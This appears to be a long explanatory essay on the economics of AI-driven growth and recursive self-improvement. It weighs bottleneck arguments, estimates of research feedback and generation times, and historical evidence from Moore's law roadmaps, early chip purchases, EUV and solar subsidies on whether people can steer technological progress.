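The strongest argument against explosive growth holds even if AI does some tasks extremely well. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats as a founding work on the economics of self-improving AI. If production needs many different tasks that substitute poorly for one another, the tasks that improve most slowly limit how fast total output can grow. A drug company with unlimited ideas for molecules, for example, still has to wait for its clinical trials.

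At the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier table, output can rise only by a limited amount if AI makes some tasks practically free and leaves the others unchanged. Output doubles if the free tasks used to account for half of all costs, rises tenfold if they accounted for 90%, and rises a hundredfold if they accounted for 99%. Spending moves to the remaining tasks, so the people who do them become better paid and a larger part of the economy depends on work whose productivity isn't rising.

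Growth has stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation, perhaps because each new machine removes one constraint and another then limits growth. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can produce steady growth.

But the argument limits output only for a given set of automated tasks, so the speed of automation matters as much as the bottleneck. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten in the example above. If that takes a century, growth is 2.3% a year, which would look ordinary, but if it takes a decade, growth is 26% a year. Once no essential task is left for people, the limit disappears, leaving only land, energy and other physical constraints.

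New tasks could keep capital from replacing people. Nordhaus discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which innovation creates complex new work for people while machines take over the old. By the time AI had mastered the jobs of 2016, people would have moved on to others. Nordhaus replies that people can stay ahead only while they set the pace of automation, because a superintelligent machine could automate new tasks faster than anyone invents them. His reply seems right, but it assumes a superintelligent machine, and whether one will arrive is still in question.

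Those who expected an explosion in growth relied on capital being able to replace people. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, defined "explosive" as growth in world output of 30% a year and found it plausible this century if AI could replace human workers. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in an explosion was unwarranted. Both works describe what would follow from AI that can do nearly all human work, not how quickly AI would spread through the economy before then.

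### When AI pays for its own computers

Economic models from 2026 add revenue to the loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power, which makes AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen inside one company long before it shows up in national output.

In the simplest version, the company's algorithms stay the same and it spends extra revenue on computing power and data. The loop accelerates if a 1% increase in both raises revenue by more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic growing much faster, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Algorithms also improved a great deal over that period, so part of the revenue growth must have come from them. A 1% increase in computing power and data alone therefore probably raises revenue by less than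 1%, though the comparison is rough because the revenue and chip figures cover different sets of companies.

The full condition adds this loop to two others: one in which AI improves its own algorithms, and one in which revenue pays for computing power used in experiments. Growth accelerates by itself if their combined strength exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the strength of the algorithm loop. They find that it would reach 1 on its own if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made research 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since early 2025 has been at most about 9%, which is a strength of roughly 0.6, so the other two loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. Their finding that AI isn't yet accelerating by itself therefore leaves out those two loops. It also averages over a period in which AI was quickly becoming more useful to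 researchers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, which agrees with the arithmetic above. But the simulation begins with software research already fully automated, and Ord argues that true singularities are harder to reach than such economic models suggest.

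The physical side of the loop may be more reliable than the software side. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about an 80% chance that building more chips would be enough to sustain acceleration even without better software or chip designs, against about 50% for software alone. Both figures are subjective estimates. But chip production depends on factories and power plants, so a loop that relies on it is likely to run much more slowly than one that only improves software.

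### What the economy shows so far

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. The economy-wide loop would need far larger effects.

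The money loop isn't closed either. AI companies have financed their spending mainly from investors rather than current revenue, so the rapid growth in chips partly reflects what investors expect AI to earn later. Users also seem to gain much more from chatbots than they pay for them, which leaves less for companies to reinvest. Local opposition is another obstacle, and in the US it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

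Weak effects on national output don't rule out fast progress inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress might accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and be slower on the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

If bottlenecks dominate, the share of spending that goes to automated work should fall as that work gets cheaper, and wages and prices should rise for the work people still do. If AI is a good substitute for people, automated work's share of spending should keep growing even as its price falls, and capital's share of income should climb well beyond 40%, toward the two-thirds at which growth would accelerate in the simple model. Capital's share can also rise for other reasons, such as expensive housing, so stronger evidence would be a rise in capital's share within industries that use AI heavily, together with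 faster productivity growth in those industries.

The most useful figure would be the rate at which AI takes over whole tasks, including the ones that currently delay the rest. The equivalent for AI companies is how much extra revenue they get from additional computing power when algorithms stay the same, which they could measure themselves.

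## Whether AI research closes the loop

AI companies now use AI for part of the research behind their next systems. If better AI speeds up this research, and faster research produces better AI, software could improve at a rising rate even without more people or chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It is the strongest current candidate for a self-improving process, because machines would supply the ideas that a growing population supplied in Kremer's loop. It could happen inside a few companies long before it changed the wider economy.

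### The condition for acceleration

Jones's idea equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), needs only one change to describe this loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do, and suppose that AI can do every research task as well as people can. Research labour then equals computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = CA

Putting this into the idea equation gives

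dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the general growth equation with a feedback exponent of

ε = λ − β

Each gain in efficiency adds to the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ. The same gain uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. Software progress therefore accelerates by itself only if λ/β is greater than 1.

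This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is 1.5, doubling research makes software 2.8 times as efficient, so the AI workforce grows by more than the next doubling requires. If it is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, and progress slows.

Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the equation describes more copies of an equally able researcher. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries instead that the equation overstates what additional researchers can do. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one of the best researchers in the field, which he finds implausible. The two views are compatible, because Ord's lower bound assumes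 that AI can already do all the research, and Tadepalli is concerned with the period before it can.

### Estimates of λ/β

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, and most estimates use this ratio. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the rate of software improvement in several fields with the growth of research inputs and estimated that λ/β is between 1 and 4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also used computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used chess programs.

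| Source | What the estimate covers | Central λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

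The central estimates cluster around the threshold, and most of the ranges span it. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates for language models that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending partly on the size of the models and on whether the estimate covers all of training or only its first stage. If research effort triples each year, λ/β would be between 0.4 and 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency also triples, which makes the ratio exactly 1.

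*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper that a Cambridge University programme published in September 2026. These estimates give a ratio of 1.39 and a feedback exponent of 0.39. Li and colleagues use them only as an illustration. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, the formula for the time until a singularity gives about 17 months.

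A λ of 1.40 is unusually high, because economists normally assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If β really is 1.01, the loop accelerates only because λ is above 1. However, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from records of steady growth, so a λ of 1 and a β of 0.72 would fit them equally well. Those values would reduce the feedback exponent to 0.28 and delay the singularity from 17 months to about 23.

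The ratio is also uncertain, and one estimate in the Cambridge paper has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that range and found a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is again about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten, because the ratio may be only barely above 1.

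### The need for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. A million extra AI researchers could not achieve much if they all had to wait for the same chips.

The effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard formula in which the elasticity of substitution between the two is about 0.83. If research initially depends equally on both, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At the elasticity of 0.5 from the previous section, the limit would be twofold. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate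 the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

The forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's article describes a simpler correction. If two-thirds of research output depends on computing power and one-third on labour, a 1% increase in AI labour raises output by a third of 1%. This divides the effective λ/β by about three, which puts it below 1. If the same correction applied to every estimate in the table, all the central figures would fall below 1, and only the upper ends of three ranges would stay above it.

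A 30-fold limit would still allow a year's progress in about 12 days, at least until ideas became much harder to find. More efficient software may also let the same chips run more experiments. The wider loops that Davidson and colleagues model could also pay for more chips before long, though the chip supply would grow more slowly than software can improve.

### When AI can do only some research tasks

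Tadepalli models the transition to automated research, when people still do some tasks. His model has two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, so both have to improve quickly.

Tadepalli calculates separate ratios for progress in efficiency and in capability, and both must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of everything else. Improving only capability lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to cover them all, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

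The efficiency ratio is 1.07. The computing power that a model needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio is so close to 1 that the choice of inputs can determine whether it is above or below 1. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, but the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and chips each counted for half of research effort, the ratio would fall to about 0.9.

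The capability ratio is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli estimated it from the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. He then estimated how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and found that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remains for people.

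The evidence for that last step is thin. Tadepalli estimated the spread from 96 tasks in METR's test set. These are mainly software tasks and, according to Ord, take a person at most 16 hours. Choosing a research direction or running a project for six months may differ from them in more than length. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

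When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, software accelerated by itself in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

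### The time each turn takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it, tested the model and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

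Suppose A grows by its own square in each generation. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If each generation takes six months, it reaches 1,806 after two years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite after any number of generations. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in generations, A reaches infinity after one generation because the equation allows infinitely many improvements to build on one another in that time.

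A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations before some finite date. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. Generation times that keep halving have a finite total. Times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on do not, so they produce no singularity, however much A grows in each generation.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example of such a loop in 1985. If AI did the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, leading to a singularity after four years. But factories can't build a new generation of chips in an hour, no matter how quickly AI designs it.

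Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, and designing a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, takes months. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out.

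If generation times fall and then reach a minimum, growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a faster constant rate. For example, if each generation doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, the doubling time also falls to a month and then stays there. Ord thinks this is quite plausible, with A eventually levelling off in an S-curve. He doesn't find it reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver ten years of progress every year.

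Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a continuous equation that includes a delay. They assume that the AI systems doing research at time t are as good as the software was D months earlier:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) [kA(t − D)]^λ

For the first D months, all research comes from systems whose quality is already set, so A can grow only by a finite amount. The same is true of every later period of D months. Any fixed delay, even one day, therefore prevents a singularity, however large λ/β is. The proof assumes that the delay applies to all AI research.

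Growth still accelerates despite the delay. If λ/β is above 1, growth approaches a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by λ/β in every period of length D. With a ratio of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, A takes about as long to grow from a thousand to a million as from a million to a trillion. Kurzweil proposed this kind of growth for technology in general.

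### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell that the loop is accelerating. They imagine an ideal observer who sees exactly when each improvement arrives and knows the average rate at the start. The observer has to decide whether improvements are still arriving at that average rate or whether each one makes the next arrive sooner by a known proportion. Chance affects every waiting time, so a few quick improvements in a row are weak evidence of acceleration.

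Let h be the size of each improvement. It raises the arrival rate of the next one by a factor of (1 + h)^ε, and the natural logarithm of that factor is

ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

For small ℓ, the number of improvements that the observer must see is about

n = (12z²/ℓ²)^(1/3)

where z depends on how often the observer may be wrong. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration, z is 1.645.

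With improvements of 10% and ε at 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, so each improvement makes the next arrive only about 4% faster on average. The formula gives n = (32.5/0.00138)^(1/3), or about 29, and an exact calculation gives 30. After 29 improvements, software is about 16 times as efficient as at the start, and improvements arrive nearly three times as often.

The table shows Li and colleagues' exact results for improvements of different sizes, again assuming that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. The total gains follow from the number and size of the improvements.

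| Size of each improvement | Number the observer must see | Total gain in efficiency | Average time until then | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in many small steps, an observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time before the singularity is still left, but if it comes in a few big jumps, they recognise it very late. The number of months depends on Li and colleagues' assumptions, and a minimum generation time would replace the singularity with very fast growth, but observers would still recognise the acceleration later if progress came in big jumps.

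Real observers see occasional model releases and benchmark scores rather than a complete list of improvements, though they may also know things the ideal observer doesn't, such as what the AI systems were working on. Ord adds that even perfect measurements over a limited period could not prove that a singularity lies ahead, because the strength of the feedback may change later. He is also wary of using METR's time horizon to measure an explosion, because a system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks METR tests but could still lack abilities such as creativity.

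### What AI companies have measured

Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted Anthropic's research and development on AI models into 378 task categories, weighted each category by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated it. Tadepalli says he could not use their work to measure capability because they published only overall shares, not the task list or individual ratings. Such shares are also easy to misread. If AI did a quarter of the work, measured by staff time, and its part became instant and free, people could spend all their time on the other three-quarters, and research would be at most 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast.

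Tests of AI on research problems have given mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but the models solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of decisions about AI research in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The increase is evidence of better research judgement, but test problems can differ considerably from the work of training a real model.

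Other figures measure activity more than results. In a report that Li and colleagues cite, OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An agent can run for days without finding anything, and more code doesn't always mean more discoveries. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

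Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate, but they base their 9% estimate in the previous section on it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher on the capability index they use than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

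The clearest sign of faster progress is METR's time horizon. It doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023, according to figures Tadepalli uses. The uncertainty ranges, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, nearly overlap. The record of software efficiency is less informative. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, but the average doesn't show whether the pace has changed.

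### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Faster progress and AI systems that are better at research form a self-improving loop only if the AI systems are causing the faster progress. More staff and more chips could also speed up research, and OpenAI has warned that increased computing power makes its measurements hard to interpret.

Both inputs have grown quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Rapid hiring began after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, just before METR's time horizon began doubling faster. Tadepalli attributes more than half of the growth in the time horizon to computing power. More recently, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour useful,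 but it also means that OpenAI was devoting far more computing power to that labour, which a loop that relies only on better software would not need.

Larger training runs can also make models more capable even if research does not speed up. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so some of the progress credited to algorithms may have depended on extra computing power.

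Poor data on training compute also affect the estimates of λ/β. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that training compute can't explain, and estimates of that compute are uncertain for models released since 2024. If researchers overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they underestimated algorithmic progress, and the true ratio is higher than the one in the table. If they made the opposite error, the true ratio is lower. Even with an accurate figure for algorithmic progress, researchers wouldn't know who found the better algorithms or how many experiments it took.

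The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. The faster doubling covers the years since 2023, and in early 2025 it was still uncertain whether AI helped engineers at all. AI's role may have grown greatly since then, but the time horizon doesn't measure how much of the recent progress AI caused.

Even a speed-up caused by AI might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI is especially good at improving one part of the training process. For instance, if software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Progress then slows unless AI also helps with the other parts. A year of rapid gains could be such a spurt or the start of a lasting acceleration.

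Experiments could distinguish between these explanations better than more records of progress could. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and testing how much of the improvement in software comes from better data. Companies could also vary how much AI labour each team gets while keeping staff and chips the same. Such tests can contradict people's impressions. For example, an early-2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, although the tools have improved a lot since then.

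CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the companies' research spending goes to running AI systems as researchers. Without that figure, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's AI researchers became better or the company paid for more of them. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

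## Whether the loop needs human direction or excludes it

Premise 5 is that the loop runs without human direction and that human direction harms it. These claims are in tension, because human direction can harm the loop only if people's choices affect it. If regulators can slow the loop down, for example, people have at least some control over its pace.

People might be able to change how fast a technology improves, change which technologies improve, stop one altogether, or keep control of research that machines carry out. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A government could make solar panels cheap years sooner than they otherwise would be, and still be unable to stop a technology that every rival country wants. Success at directing human engineers would also be weak evidence that people could direct machines that design their own successors.

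### The case that nobody steers

Kurzweil's chart of computing covers two world wars and the Great Depression, yet its points stay close to a single curve. US output per person has grown at much the same average rate since 1820, despite a civil war, the Depression and an enormous expansion of government. If upheavals on that scale did not permanently change these trends, a new regulation could hardly do so. Kurzweil finds it remarkable that such smooth trends come out of "an intense human drama of innovation and competition".

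The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argue that steering is likely to fail because regulators rely on models simple enough for a person to understand, while an economy is complex and chaotic. They add that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that the system has no backup if the people at the top are corrupt. Andreessen makes a similar argument based on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", in which the people closest to each purchase hold the information that an economy depends on, and no central planner can collect it.

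Those who hold back also lose out to competitors. Kurzweil calls giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. He expects broad bans to drive research underground, where less responsible people would do it. He also predicts that progress will "get out of our control", because people without enhanced brains will think too slowly to keep up.

The growth record can support only the argument from smooth trends. Kurzweil's prediction is about a time when machines do most of the thinking, so twentieth-century data can't test it. He also supports regulatory oversight and "fine grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, so he evidently thinks people can change technology's course even if they can't halt it.

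### What a smooth curve can hide

A total can be smooth even if people steer every part of it. Suppose 100 companies of equal size each see their output swing by about 20% a year for unrelated reasons, including their managers' decisions. Their combined output swings by only about 2%, because most of the ups and downs cancel out. A smooth total is evidence that no single decision dominated, but together the decisions may have mattered a great deal.

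Wars and depressions affect many companies at once, so their effects don't cancel out. A smooth trend through them is therefore better evidence that the loop excludes human direction. But the charts make even large effects hard to see. On a logarithmic chart of Nordhaus's seven-trillion-fold fall in the cost of a calculation, a decision that halved the cost would move the line by only about 2% of the chart's height.

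The largest break in Nordhaus's record comes around 1944, during the Second World War, and marks the start of rapid growth. Governments were then paying for electronic machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. Three of the five machines that Kurzweil uses to illustrate his paradigms also did government work, on the 1890 US census, wartime codebreaking and the first space launches.

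A trend can also be steady because people work to keep it steady. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees by running the heater harder on cold days, so someone who saw only the temperature might conclude that neither the weather nor the heater had any effect. The steady growth in chip density between 1971 and 2014 looks similar, since companies increased their research effort 18-fold over that period and were often working to a target.

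### The first customers for chips

The integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Early chips were too expensive for most uses, but in rockets and missiles, weight and reliability mattered more than price. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the view that two government purchases moved chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo Moon missions would use chips, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer, according to the Computer History Museum.

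The table uses figures from History of Computer Communications, a website on the industry's origins. The column for other buyers is the total minus the government's purchases.

| Year | All chip sales ($ million) | US government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

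The government was practically the only customer at first. Other buyers arrived within a few years, after manufacturers had gained experience on military and space orders. Private buyers might have started the market anyway, but probably later, because few of them had a reason to pay so much.

The purchases also left room for competition. EEJournal reports that in April 1962, Apollo's engineers ordered 200 chips from Fairchild at $29.10 each and received such orders within days, while they were still waiting for 64 chips from Texas Instruments at $1,000 each. NASA and the Air Force decided what they needed, and companies competed over how to make it. The agencies' decisions were deliberate and very likely changed the technology's pace, though neither agency was aiming for the wider result of cheap computers for everyone.

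### How the industry planned Moore's law

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reports the view of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil prefers to see it as one case of a general evolutionary process.

Many historians of the industry are closer to Isaac's view. Mollick (2006) treats Moore's law as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy and argues that foreign competition turned it into an accepted fact. Even the writer Virginia Postrel, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", calls the law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy in *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*.

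*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, explains why a company would promote such a prophecy. Intel could not shrink transistors alone, because it depended on other companies to develop materials and manufacturing equipment at the right time. Moore and his colleagues therefore promoted the law throughout the industry, and later helped create formal plans, called roadmaps, to coordinate the work.

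In *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), William Spencer and Thomas Seidel, who worked at the industry research consortium SEMATECH, trace this planning to a series of workshops that about 20 planners from American chip companies organised in 1987 and 1988. The workshops shaped the first five-year plan of SEMATECH, which the companies and the federal government funded together to make American manufacturers more competitive.

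In 1991 a government advisory committee held a workshop on whether US companies could develop a process for making 120-nanometre circuit features by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Participants generally thought they could, but companies questioned whether the faster pace would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over the planning, with Gordon Moore as chair of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas to write a 15-year roadmap.

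To set targets, the organisers began with a table of future feature sizes and chip complexity that continued past trends. Eleven working groups, covering subjects such as chip design and packaging, then worked out what their technologies would have to achieve by each date. The groups also received shares of a cost target. Lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, was allowed 35% of the cost of processing a silicon wafer, and cleaning was allowed 20%. The groups circulated drafts and debated them until they agreed.

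For the 1994 edition of the chip roadmap, the planners assumed chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the planners could not agree on how much progress would slow, so they kept Moore's law. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which research to fund. The past trend thus became a target that guided the work needed to continue it. In 1998 the roadmap became international, with members from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, according to *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*.

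### Whether the roadmap changed the pace

The economist Kenneth Flamm (2020) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that a new generation of chip manufacturing arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, and every two years after that. Each generation roughly halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, transistors become 21% cheaper each year on a three-year cycle and 29% cheaper on a two-year cycle. After twelve years, they cost a sixteenth of their original price on the slower cycle and a sixty-fourth on the faster one.

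Flamm traces the change to the roadmap process, which SEMATECH sponsored to speed up new manufacturing technology. He writes that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for over a decade.

The word "apparently" matters because manufacturers beat the published schedule rather than simply following it. The 1994 roadmap still scheduled a new generation every three years, with 130-nanometre features in 2004 and 70-nanometre features in 2010. Manufacturers reached 130 nanometres around 2002, and Intel was making 22-nanometre chips by 2012. Flamm also notes that Intel had fallen up to three years behind memory-chip makers and adopted a two-year cycle to catch up. Competition and coordination probably reinforced each other, because a company that wanted to move faster still needed its suppliers to be ready.

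The planners could not keep up the faster pace indefinitely. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and by Flamm's estimate Intel's next generation took almost five years. Flamm dates the last official roadmap to 2012, around when Intel and others reportedly withdrew. According to MIT Technology Review, the industry association still published a 2015 edition, in which it predicted that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense by 2021. The industry abandoned the roadmap in 2016. Expectations alone could not have produced Moore's law, because companies could then have kept it going by continuing to expect it.

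Chips kept improving without the roadmap, so not all later progress depended on it. The roadmap's history is strong evidence that people deliberately aimed for a particular pace, and moderate evidence that their coordination sped up progress. Physics and cost limited what they could achieve.

### Decades of work on one machine

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography needed a longer commitment. It prints smaller features with very short-wavelength light, which air and ordinary lenses absorb. According to Spencer and Seidel, the roadmap's lithography group expected in 1994 that the industry would eventually have to replace its existing optical methods, but the group had no preferred successor.

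Researchers in Japan and the United States began working on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s. From 1997, a group of companies led by Intel paid US national laboratories to develop it. The Dutch company ASML then turned it into a commercial machine, with investment from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, its main customers. Chip makers began using it for mass production only around 2019.

For most of those years, EUV had almost no sales to pay for its improvement. Governments and companies had to choose and fund it long before they knew it would work. Its history is an argument against the idea that a technology advances without anyone choosing to advance it. It is not an argument for state planning in particular, because most of the later money was private.

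### Solar subsidies and nuclear power

Governments also sped up solar power by paying people to use it. In 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. The size of the effect depends on how much production lowers costs. If subsidies led manufacturers to make 16 times as many panels as they otherwise would have, cumulative production would double four extra times. Under Wright's law, with the exponent of 0.38 estimated for solar, that would make panels about 65% cheaper. If only half of the link between production and cost reflects a real effect of experience, as wartime production suggests, panels would be about 41% cheaper.

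If Moore's law holds for solar panels, the subsidies made no difference to their price. That seems unlikely, but the solar data cannot yet rule it out. Solar also fits the argument about smooth totals, because the worldwide price of modules fell fairly steadily even though countries introduced and cut subsidies at different times.

The growth of nuclear power, by contrast, slowed. In 1973 President Nixon proposed Project Independence, which Andreessen describes as a plan for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. The United States had about 100 reactors by then. Andreessen blames "bad ideas" that "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, especially the precautionary principle, the rule that people should prove a technology safe before using it widely. Regulation and public opposition contributed, but so did rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand, so it is hard to say how much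 of the slowdown was deliberate.

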